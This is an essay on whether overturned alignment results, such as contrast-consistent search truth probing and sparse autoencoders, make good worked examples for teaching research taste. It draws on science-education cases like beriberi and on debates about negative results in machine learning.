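# Teaching Research Taste with Overturned Alignment Results

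## Research taste and what it means for a result to be overturned

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to choose, which experiment to run and which result to believe. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Taste matters a good deal in this field because many of its questions have no agreed test to settle them.

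Some alignment results drew in many researchers and later looked much weaker than they had at first. The two best documented are unsupervised truth probing, a 2022 technique for finding out what a language model has stored as true, and sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal numbers into concepts that a person can name. Teachers could present such reversals as worked examples, which students follow step by step to a known outcome. Whether they should depends heavily on what a careful reader could have noticed beforehand, using only the original paper and the knowledge of the time. If nobody could have foreseen the problems, the story may be good history, but it is hard to see how it would train anyone's judgment.

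### What researchers mean by taste

In *My research process*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind, defines research taste broadly as all the intuition and judgment a researcher uses to make open-ended decisions with no obvious answer. Choosing a problem is one such decision. Researchers face others every week, such as whether a strange result is a discovery or an artifact, whether an experiment will distinguish between two hypotheses, and which claim to emphasize when the findings are messy.

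The interpretability researcher Chris Olah uses "taste" more narrowly. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) describes it, roughly, as the ability to choose good problems to work on. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah broadened this slightly to include choosing good ways to approach a problem, and distinguished taste from technique, such as a chemist's skill in handling glassware.

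The two usages are compatible. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in AI models, splits it into strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (choosing how to work on it), and Olah's definition mainly covers the strategic half. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a more recent attempt, lists three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Two rules for good research taste* adds knowing which papers are worth reading.

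The broad definition is more useful for overturned results. A student who spent a year extending a method that later proved disappointing had chosen a problem badly, in Olah's sense. But the student chose it because they had read a paper and believed it.

### Why feedback on taste is slow and scarce

People improve at most skills because they find out quickly what they did wrong. Olah explains that research taste is different because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher finds out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. At three or four times a year, that is fifteen or twenty times in a five-year doctorate. Nanda compares the learner to a neural network at the start of training, which performs badly and needs many varied examples to improve. Researchers can get feedback on how they read a plot within minutes or days, but they may wait years for feedback on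 their choice of project, so tactical taste tends to grow faster than strategic taste.

Taste can be measured where feedback is fast, though nobody has a comparable measure for choosing a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn built tasks with quick, checkable scores and defined experimental taste as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time has twice the taste. By that measure, the best AI model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of their expert baseline, which was the best human attempt on each task.

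For a learner, asking a more experienced colleague is much quicker than waiting for the outcome, but the answers are noisy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score research proposals written by an AI model. They then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others. Before any discussion, the preferences matched 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. After the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68 percent among judgments held with strong confidence, but this was based on only 65 comparisons. Across all judgments, agreement after discussion was 49 percent, no better than before. Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and some came from one person misreading the text.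 None of the proposals had been carried out, so the experiment can't show who was right. The results do suggest that a student should not rely on one mentor's opinion to settle whether an idea is good.

An overturned result is attractive as teaching material because years of other people's work support the verdict. In *How to do research*, John Schulman says that people develop taste in problems by watching which ideas prosper and which ones researchers forget.

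### Activations, probes, baselines and downstream tasks

Four technical terms recur in both of the main cases.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It converts its input into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's **activations**. For the input "Are cats mammals? Yes", a layer halfway through the stack may hold several thousand numbers for the last word alone, and nobody can interpret them by eye.

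A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to read out some property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A researcher trains a probe on its activations to label each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about grammar, even though the network's task is not to label parts of speech. The probe's success does not show whether the network uses that information to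 judge the text.

Suppose the probe scores 87.8. Belinkov asks whether that is high or low, which we can't tell from the score alone. If 85 of every 100 words in the test are nouns, a program that always answers "noun" scores 85. That program is a **baseline**, a simpler method (or chance) against which to compare a new method's score. Baselines can score well. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent using layers whose weights were still random. A probe that identifies 98 of 100 digits correctly may therefore not be evidence of anything the network learned in training.

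Belinkov also describes a stricter check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher retrains the probe on random labels and subtracts that score from the score on the true labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, it has been memorizing. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports the current consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Hewitt and Liang's check was in print before truth probing appeared, which will matter when we ask what readers could have known.

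The last term is **downstream task**, which means a practical task that can be stated without mentioning the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, chose the task of detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot has harmful intent. The company running the chatbot wants to catch harmful requests and doesn't care how. A new method can therefore lose to one that uses fewer resources, and everyone will see that it lost. A goal such as "find features that people can interpret" makes failure much harder to see, because it partly describes what the method was built to produce.

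### The two main cases

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to recover what a model has stored as true even when the text it produces is false. CCS trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores, without using labels that show which answers are correct. If it worked as hoped, people could check a model's honesty on questions they could not answer themselves.

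A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Latents often get human-readable labels. Smith and colleagues say the original hope was to find a canonical set of true concepts inside the model. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks recalls that many people saw SAEs as a step towards a complete and highly accurate account of a model's computation.

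### Four ways to overturn a result

A result is overturned when much of its field later rejects its main interpretation or promised use, even if the measurements were correct. This definition is broader than retraction, which matters because the measurements usually survive. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning and found that advances often disappear under scrutiny or apply less widely than people had hoped. These are two different ways for a result to disappoint, and it helps to distinguish four.

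*The measurement was wrong.* A common cause is leakage, where the training data contains information about the test answers. *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, cites a review of 24 papers on predicting preterm birth, 21 of which had leakage. Burns and colleagues disclosed a similar problem. One of their six models had trained on most of the test datasets, including some of the test items, so they left it out of their averages.

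*The measurement was right, but a simpler method matches it.* The score stands, but it is no longer a reason to credit the new ingredient. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data, then got similar results with simple methods without SAEs. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team says it was "initially tricked" by good results, and that the gains disappeared each time it tried hard to find a strong baseline. Marks adds that a strong baseline also shows the task was easier than it looked, so the earlier success was always weaker evidence for the method than it seemed.

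*The measurement was right, but the interpretation does not follow.* Smith and colleagues nearly made this mistake. They had taken harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and the two sets turned out to differ in trivial formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have scored very well on "harmful intent" by detecting brackets, and its accuracy, though correctly measured, would not have shown that it detected intent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) made this type of objection to truth probing in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, arguing that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which need not be knowledge.

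*The method works, but not for the use that made it exciting.* An SAE helped Smith and colleagues notice the brackets. They still think SAEs are worth keeping, above all for exploring puzzling behavior, but SAEs did worse than ordinary probes on the harmful-intent task, and the team no longer expects them to transform the field. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept much of the same evidence but interpret it more favorably. They argue that SAEs may be weaker for acting on concepts we already know, yet especially powerful for discovering ones we don't. So calling a result "overturned" is partly a judgment about which promise mattered, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

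The two main cases belong mostly to the last three kinds. Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS on ordinary prompts and got high accuracy, as the original paper had. They disputed what that accuracy meant and noted that a standard statistical technique did nearly as well. Researchers questioned SAEs because of comparisons with simple baselines, disappointing performance on downstream tasks, and doubts about whether the latents were the model's own concepts.

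These kinds of failure differ in how easily a student could have noticed them. A student who has only the paper will often miss leakage, since finding it may require the data and the code. A missing baseline is far easier to catch, because the reader can look at the results table and ask what the simplest possible method would have scored. Doubting an interpretation takes more imagination, because the reader has to think of an alternative explanation that the paper doesn't mention. The hardest failure to predict is a result that turns out not to be useful for its intended purpose. There may be no downstream test at publication, so the reader can only ask what such a test would look like and how long the field should wait for one.

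## The case for teaching overturned results as worked examples

Hardly anyone has argued in print that alignment students should study truth probing or sparse autoencoders as overturned results. Anyone making the case has to draw on work in science education and the teaching of statistics, a debate within machine learning about publishing failures, and what alignment researchers say about their own field. These writers agree that students should see research go wrong, but for different reasons, some of which would support teaching a medical mistake from the 1890s equally well.

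### Learning a method from the error behind it

The fullest argument comes from science education. Allchin (2012), in *Teaching the Nature of Science through Scientific Errors*, compares leaving error out of science lessons to teaching medicine without disease. Teachers usually tell students that science is "tentative" and stop there. Allchin thinks this does harm, because people who know only that science can be wrong use that to dismiss climate research or vaccines. Students need to know how particular claims fail so that they can look for specific flaws instead of doubting everything equally.

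Allchin's inventory sorts errors by the stage at which they enter the research.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Allchin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Impure samples, badly executed procedures | Contaminated samples led researchers to link a virus to chronic fatigue syndrome |
| Observation | Too few cases, missing controls, observers who see what they expect | The drug Avastin seemed to help breast cancer patients until larger studies found no benefit |
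| Concepts | Mistaking correlation for causation, overlooking other explanations | E. O. Wilson explained insect societies by their genetics, and later largely recanted |
| Communication | Incomplete reporting, misplaced trust, publicity ahead of criticism | NASA promoted a paper on bacteria with arsenic in their DNA before other scientists could examine it |

Most kinds of error have a method that guards against them, and historically the error tended to come first. Researchers adopted blind trials because of the placebo effect, calibration because instruments malfunction, and randomization because samples turned out to be biased. Controlled experiments guard against coincident variables, which vary together so that either could be the cause. Allchin finds no clear statement of this method, and no use of the word "control" for it, before the middle of the nineteenth century. Seeing what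 went wrong without a control teaches a student what the control is for.

The scheme carries over to alignment fairly easily. Smith and colleagues found that trivial formatting separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, which is an example of a coincident variable. A baseline serves much the same purpose for a probe as a control group does for a drug. The objection that truth probing finds whatever is most prominent in the activations falls under overlooked explanations.

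Allchin prefers to teach these lessons with historical cases rather than students' own mistakes, partly because of an incident in a college lab. A student was measuring how much product an enzyme had made over time. The amount rose steadily, except for one reading of zero in the middle. Allchin suggested that someone had forgotten to add a reagent to that tube, which happens to professionals too, and that the student could drop the point. The student insisted that there had been no mistake, and so missed the lesson. People can examine a dead scientist's error more calmly than their own. Student projects are also too narrow to reveal some errors, such as the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes.

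Allchin wants teachers to use these cases for "guided inquiry" rather than narrate them as stories. The teacher leads students through the scientist's research and stops at each decision, so that students reason with the evidence available at the time.

### A worked case: beriberi in Java

Allchin's *Of Rice and Men*, from the SHiPS Resource Center, is a classroom exercise about Christiaan Eijkman, a Dutch doctor who studied beriberi in Java from 1886. Beriberi weakens and can paralyze the limbs, and it is sometimes fatal. The notes for teachers treat "not knowing the right answer" as one of the most important parts of the exercise, so the class starts from what Eijkman knew. Robert Koch had recently identified the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera, and beriberi broke out in armies, navies and prisons, where people live close together, so a bacterium was a sensible guess at the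 cause.

In 1890 Eijkman noticed that the hospital's chickens were staggering like his patients. He moved them, and they recovered. It turned out that they had been eating white rice left over from the officers' table, until a new cook decided that "civilian" chickens should have half-polished rice, which keeps some of its reddish outer layer. Eijkman found that polished rice made healthy chickens sick and that the polishings cured them. He concluded that the white part of the grain carried the bacterium and the outer layer held an antidote. Here Allchin asks students how a skeptic might otherwise interpret the findings, and what test would answer that skeptic.

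In 1896 A. G. Vorderman, a health official, surveyed 100 prisons holding nearly 280,000 people. Beriberi affected 1 in 39 prisoners where they ate polished rice and 1 in 10,000 where they ate half-polished rice. Vorderman also checked whether poor hygiene could explain the difference. Beriberi appeared in 41 percent of prisons with impermeable floors and 41 percent of those with permeable floors, and it was slightly less common in badly ventilated prisons than in well-ventilated ones.

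The measurements were sound and changing the rice cured people, but the explanation was wrong. Eijkman's successor, Gerrit Grijns, proposed that polished rice lacked something the body needs. He found that tapioca and sago also made chickens sick, and that certain beans cured them. Chemists isolated the missing nutrient, thiamine, in 1925. According to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, Eijkman at first doubted the deficiency theory and thought a poison in the rice was more likely.

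A careful student could have raised doubts before Grijns did. Eijkman never isolated the bacterium, even with Koch's techniques. He could not pass the disease from one chicken to another, or from patients to chickens by injecting blood. To explain this, he suggested that the microbe stayed in the gut and made a toxin there, perhaps out of starch. This would also have fit the tapioca result, since tapioca is starch. A student who notices this has learned to ask what evidence would count against an explanation, and it is good to ask the same about a probe that supposedly detects truth.

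Beriberi works so well as a lesson that it weakens the argument for using newer examples. Nobody disputes the verdict, and Eijkman is long dead. The researchers behind truth probing and sparse autoencoders are still working, and one of them may interview the student for a job. Allchin's reasoning strongly supports teaching errors, but it relies on emotional distance, which is easier to find with old errors.

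### What machine learning students pick up from papers

Some reasons to teach failures are particular to machine learning, starting with how its researchers learn to do research. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) summarizes discussions at a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Participants found it strange that they had earned doctorates without taking a class on research methods. Students instead work out the norms from peers, reviews and papers, and may conclude that a paper's purpose is to beat the best existing score.

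Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, ask lecturers to teach important negative results. They call a result negative when a method does not perform significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. This covers new methods that fail to improve on old ones and established methods that turn out to be worse than people expected. Truth probing and sparse autoencoders would fit in the second group.

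Their two teaching examples suit a technical course well. Recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, struggled to learn connections between distant steps because the training signal shrank on its way back through the network. Bengio and colleagues analyzed this problem in 1994, and lecturers now use it to motivate the design that fixed it. The second case is adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that cause a network to misclassify them. Both cases show students how networks fail, but they give only indirect support to a class on taste because neither is about researchers believing a result too readily.

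*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It proposes that the big conferences review and publish criticism of earlier papers, and it lists prominent work that other researchers later challenged. One paper, which won an award at a leading conference in 2022, compressed a training dataset into a small synthetic one and presented this as a way to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, that a standard technique outperformed it, and that the supporting proof relied too heavily on its assumptions. In another example, a paper in *Nature* and two highlighted conference papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop patterns like those in mammals' brains.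 Critics found that the researchers' own subtle design choices had produced the patterns.

Schaeffer and colleagues write about the scientific record and make no proposal about teaching, but their examples are evidence against trusting prizes and famous journals instead of judging a paper oneself. They also observe that junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous lab's result often doubt themselves. A student who has studied a few reversals would at least consider that the result might be wrong. The examples are anecdotes, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disputes probably have another side. In one case, critics of a defense against adversarial examples found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. A class on an overturned result should therefore examine the refutation as closely as the original.

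The best precedent for teaching a recent reversal comes from statistics. In *A Guide to Teaching Data Science*, Hicks and Irizarry (2016) say that the only way they know to teach skepticism is with real examples. In their course at Harvard in spring 2016, they gave students the data from a 2015 paper that had found gender bias in Dutch research funding, and asked whether they were convinced. The class then turned to admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where an apparent bias against women disappeared once students compared men and women applying to the same subject. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals vanishes or reverses within the groups that make them up. It can happen when women apply more often to subjects that reject most applicants. Students then went back to the Dutch data, split it by research area, and found that the apparent bias disappeared there too.

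A published critique had made the same point in 2015, so the class was studying a reversal only months old. The class shows that an overturned result can be taught in a single lecture when the data fit on a page and one new calculation changes the conclusion. Hicks and Irizarry considered the course a success but did not measure whether students became better skeptics, so evidence on whether people learn from others' errors has to come from other sources.

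### Published papers are a biased sample

A student who reads only published papers sees mostly successes. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that experienced researchers got much of their judgment from failures that were never published. They remember what they tried and abandoned, and they hear about other people's failed attempts in conversation. Newcomers have neither source. One beginner, commenting on Nanda's guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, wondered how to tell in advance whether a method would be useful, since papers seem to contain only the results researchers found useful.

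The skew can be large. Lee cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Suppressed failures may not explain the entire gap, because researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt.

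For machine learning, the most useful evidence is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow and similar problems faster. Of 82 papers, 76 reported beating a standard numerical method and only 4 reported doing worse, but 60 of the 76 had used a weak baseline. A student who read all 82 without checking the baselines would conclude that machine learning nearly always wins.

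Some of the papers compared a fast, rough machine learning answer with a slow, precise conventional one. That comparison is unfair because conventional solvers also run faster when the user accepts a rougher answer. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the same reasoning could show a solver to be far faster than itself. Other papers chose a conventional method that was slow for the problem at hand. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results against stronger baselines, the baseline beat the machine learning method in seven. The papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains, which suggests that a very large improvement is a reason to check the baseline.

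Without negative results, it is also difficult to work out what caused the positive ones, as *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) argues. If a method has five parts and the researchers report only the combination that worked, readers can't tell which parts mattered.

All of this is a good reason to show students failures, but famous reversals are an odd choice because they don't represent what usually goes wrong. Truth probing and sparse autoencoders became well known because they first looked like successes, whereas no one hears of most failed projects. Two cases can teach a student why a promising result might not hold up, but not how often that happens. For that, a student would need something like McGreivy and Hakim's review, or a supervisor willing to talk about abandoned projects.

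Lee sorts failures into flawed methods, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where no one can tell which happened. These categories help identify what the famous cases can offer. Lee thinks a flawed method is worth documenting only if the mistake is common enough that others would otherwise repeat it. Weak baselines easily meet that standard, at least in the fluid-flow literature, but an unusual bug in one lab's code would not.

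### Why readers in alignment have to do the checking

The remaining argument is specific to alignment. McGreivy and Hakim could rerun their comparisons because conventional solvers provide a reference answer, which alignment researchers often lack. They can test truth probing on questions with known answers, but they then have to argue that the success carries over to questions nobody can answer. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against one. Errors can therefore survive for a long time. In an 80,000 Hours interview quoted in *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, Nanda said that human intuition is "not good enough" for picking out true claims, and that downstream tasks are a somewhat better guide to what matters.

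Readers also can't rely on someone else to have checked. Preprints and blog posts reach them before review, and formal review is under strain. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and that reviewers have only a few weeks, often too little time to find a deep flaw. Lee cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews for another major conference, ICLR, in 2026. Criticism often appears on blogs and social media, where an author's following can count for more than the evidence. Smith and colleagues announced their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in a post, which someone reading only the earlier papers could easily miss. Schaeffer and colleagues think early-career researchers suffer most, because they have the least experience telling solid findings from flawed ones.

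This argument makes a good case for training alignment students to read skeptically, but it is less clear that alignment's own overturned results are the right material. If nobody can check the original claim against a known answer, the same may be true of the refutation, and a teacher who presents the refutation as correct could be teaching another mistake. Comparisons with baselines partly solve this problem. Students can test whether a simple probe matches a sparse autoencoder at detecting harmful requests, even if nobody knows what the model's "true concepts" are. The argument therefore favors building a class around comparisons students can check and treating the larger interpretive disputes as open.

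Recent cases also have a practical advantage over the beriberi case, because students will use the same tools in their own projects. Eijkman's work with chickens can teach a student to look for another explanation, but a recent case can also teach them to try a probe before spending three months on a sparse autoencoder. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

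## The objections: taste comes from practice, and failures can teach the wrong lesson

Someone could agree that students should see research go wrong and still not want a class on truth probing or sparse autoencoders. Taste may come almost entirely from doing research and getting feedback, in which case studying other people's mistakes is a poor use of time. The class might also make students worse at judging papers.

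### Learning taste by doing research

Nanda's comparison between a learner and a neural network also suggests which kinds of practice help most. A network can learn by reinforcement, where rewards follow its attempts, or from labeled examples, where it is given the right answers. Doing research resembles reinforcement with very late rewards, and a good mentor speeds up the learning by supplying labels. Nanda suggests that before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the student should predict the mentor's answer and reasoning. If the mentor disagrees, the student should find out why, repeat the argument back in their own words and ask what they have missed.

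The exercises in *Research Taste Exercises* have the same purpose. In one, Olah has students list their research ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings they still disagree with after some thought. In another, students watch what happens when other people try an idea they also had. Someone who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they pursue, so other researchers will eventually publish some of them. Olah admits that this can be uncomfortable, but the student can compare a real result with their own expectation without having to do the project.

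A course built on two overturned results seems to offer little practice by comparison. A mentor can comment on ten of a student's own ideas in an hour, while the course offers two examples whose outcomes the student already knows. Mentors' ratings are unreliable, though. The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Olah accepts that the feedback is noisy and hopes to make up for it with quantity, which works only if the ratings contain some signal.

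Nanda also doubts that people become skeptical because someone tells them to. To the person doing it, research with too little skepticism just feels like research. Watching one's own exciting idea fail does seem to help. Nanda often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas and handle criticism badly, and finds that a few failures help them a lot. This is nearly the opposite of Allchin's view that students learn better from a past scientist's error than from their own. Both views come from teaching experience, and both could be right. Allchin's student was defending one odd reading in a lab exercise, which is much easier than defending a project that has produced nothing for six weeks.

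There is some evidence that the effects of a short class wear off. *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship*, a 2023 review, describes a one-hour module that Sacco and Brown gave to 49 psychology graduate students. It covered questionable research practices, meaning the things researchers do to improve their chances of a publishable result. A week later the students found these practices less acceptable than before. After two months their acceptance had risen again, though not quite to its original level.

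Nanda advises newcomers to mostly ignore taste at first. He suggests they spend no more than a month on the basics, then do a series of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with at least an hour after each to work out what went wrong. Olah similarly thinks taste requires both theoretical knowledge and hands-on familiarity with a field. A student who has never trained a probe can memorize the rule that probes need baselines, but won't know how tempting it is to skip the baseline when the first result looks good.

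### Where Nanda and Olah leave room for case studies

Neither thinks practice is the only source of taste. Nanda treats published papers as extra training data, biased but useful, and advises students to predict a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them. Nanda also estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't skeptical enough and often didn't test a simple, boring explanation for what they saw. New researchers tend to assume that everything in a paper was there for a good reason. Nanda says that engaging critically with a paper's flaws is "also very educational". Nanda suggests, as a starter project, rebuilding a later set of truth probes on a newer model and trying to break them, which is already close to a class on an overturned result.

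Olah recommends reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Another of Olah's exercises is to ask how your own taste, or your community's, has been wrong over the last few years. Truth probing and sparse autoencoders are obvious candidates. In Olah's version, though, students have to find the error themselves, in a community whose judgment they probably share.

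So the objection from practice depends on what the class replaces. Predicting the results of an old paper for an afternoon takes little time and follows Nanda's own advice, but almost everyone would consider it a mistake to replace a first research project with a term of case studies.

### Learning to dismiss papers instead of testing them

Once people know that a result failed, its flaws tend to look obvious, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Students may conclude that the original researchers were careless and that they themselves would have known better. They may also decide that it is safest to doubt any exciting paper.

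A student who becomes more skeptical of all papers can easily seem to have better judgment. Suppose a student reads five sound papers and five flawed ones. Before the class, the student believes four of the sound papers and three of the flawed ones. Afterwards, the student believes only two of the sound papers and one of the flawed ones. A test that used only flawed papers would show a large improvement, because the student now rejects four instead of two. But the student has also stopped believing two sound papers, and is no better at telling the two groups apart.

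Psychologists who study misinformation have argued about this problem. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) discusses an online game in which players spread fake news to learn how it works. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Two of these researchers re-analyzed the data, separating general doubt from the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and found that in all but two cases players had only become more doubtful. In the team's new experiment, with 150 Indian participants, neither measure changed. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They re-analyzed 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants in total, and found that people got better at telling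 reliable from unreliable news without becoming more skeptical overall.

Judging headlines is very different from judging research papers, so neither result is much evidence about a class for alignment students. Studies of professional researchers are more relevant, and they show that researchers can doubt sound work too. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes a project that repeated 21 social science experiments. On average, 43 percent of the psychologists surveyed gave a finding at least an even chance of failing to replicate, and they also doubted some findings that did replicate. Still, researchers' predictions were strongly related to which findings replicated.

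*Teaching open and reproducible scholarship* reports that a one-hour lecture on such failures modestly lowered 194 students' trust in psychologists' work but did not affect their plans for graduate study. The survey didn't measure whether the students became better at spotting weak studies. Master's students who took a longer course in the Netherlands liked it but said it had left them pessimistic.

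The teachers of that course still want it in the standard curriculum. Sarafoglou and colleagues argue that without proper teaching, students' opinions about the crisis tend to be "quite radical, superficial, or even emotional", quoting an earlier paper on the one-hour lecture. This is a good reply to the objection, especially in alignment. Even if no teacher discusses sparse autoencoders, students will hear on social media that they don't work.

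### Applying old failures to new systems

Students can also remember a failure correctly and apply it to the wrong thing. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a case of this in language research. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested systems that answered questions about a passage of text. The best system scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test, but only 39 after an algorithm added distracting sentences to the passages. This important result rightly lowered expectations.

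Researchers kept citing it as evidence about "current" systems after a new generation of models had replaced the ones in the study. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, cutting the error rate in half. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a very similar design scored 96 percent. Bowman calls this habit underclaiming and worries that it leaves researchers unprepared for what AI systems can do.

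A class on sparse autoencoders could easily have the same effect. Smith and colleagues tested particular autoencoders on particular tasks, and researchers still dispute how far the results extend. A student who remembers only that "SAEs lost to probes" may assume the same of a later design that nobody has compared with a probe. To avoid Bowman's problem, a teacher would have to say which versions failed, on which tasks, and when.

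### Ambitious ideas often look weak at first

The note containing Olah's exercises also quotes Christian Szegedy, who helped invent batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks. Szegedy says most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from respected mentors, and most of his good work began with ideas that everyone called useless or uninteresting. The note also quotes Sergey Gorbunov, who tells graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all, then jokes that this advice can be used to overturn itself.

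Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns about survivorship bias. Successful researchers who ignored their mentors get asked how they succeeded, while those who ignored their mentors and spent three years on a dead end do not. Olah also suspects that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive. The caution about survivorship bias also applies to a course on famous failures, which selects its examples by outcome, as Szegedy may have done from memory.

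Some very successful papers had flaws that a class on overturned results would teach students to look for. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize researchers who combine several techniques without testing which of them matter. Yet they acknowledge that the 2012 paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, did this too, and that several of its techniques later proved unnecessary. The paper was a breakthrough, and they accept that the extra experiments may not have justified delaying it. They also criticize the batch normalization paper, in which Ioffe and Szegedy explained the technique's success with a vaguely defined idea that later work called into question. Researchers kept using the technique anyway. Lipton and Steinhardt still defend their standards, which often take only a few extra days to meet, but they would rather see a paper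 that breaks them than not see the idea at all.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) also gives a general reason to expect people to give up on new ideas too readily, called the hot stove effect. People who repeat what worked and avoid what failed become biased against options that look worse at first than they really are. Suppose a type of project succeeds half the time, and students abandon it if their first two attempts fail. A quarter of them will give up and never learn that they were unlucky. Students whose first attempts succeed will carry on, and later failures will correct their optimism. Mistaken pessimism therefore lasts longer than mistaken optimism. A course made up of two famous failures gives every student the same experience as the quarter who gave up.

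Denrell and March find that the bias works particularly against risky and novel options, which include a lot of alignment research. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but people then stay longer with options that really are bad.

Alignment researchers have argued about whether their own field is too dismissive. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), johnswentworth suggests that newcomers tend to propose the same flawed ideas, and that training could get them past this stage faster. The most common idea was to train an AI to help align other AIs. Evan Hubinger replied that this was a set of research topics nobody had yet worked out, not a bad idea. The commenter moridinamael worried that people were rejecting ideas because they weren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is. Quintin Pope thought the field was "too quick to dismiss potentially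 useful ideas", often for the wrong reasons.

johnswentworth answered that surprises are certain in a new field, so a plan that can't survive them will fail, and that researchers often have plenty of evidence from similar cases without running a formal experiment. If an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should move on, perhaps leaving one or two to look more closely. This is a sensible way to divide up a field's effort. For a student, however, it makes a great deal depend on whether the original dismissal was right.

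Radford Neal commented that a newcomer may be told an idea won't work because of some problem, when the field needs someone to notice that the objection is wrong. He thought this was easier to notice when the dismissal is in a paper than when it comes from a mentor in conversation. If he is right, reading a published refutation has one advantage over the mentoring that Nanda and Olah recommend, as long as the teacher lets students argue with the refutation.

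### Naming the researchers

Teaching an overturned result also means naming the people who produced it. Lipton and Steinhardt took many of their examples of bad habits from their own papers and preferred the work of established researchers for the rest. They wanted to avoid singling out junior students, who might suffer for it and could not reply on equal terms. The truth-probing paper, which Steinhardt later co-authored, is an awkward example by their standard because its first author, Collin Burns, was a doctoral student at the time.

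Teachers can reduce the problem by starting from researchers' criticism of their own work. The sparse autoencoder case is a good example because Smith and colleagues published their own disappointing results. According to *No harm in being self-corrective*, members of the public find researchers more credible when they criticize themselves. That is reassuring for people who volunteer a correction, but it is weak evidence of how a future employer will see someone whose paper has become a standard example of failure.

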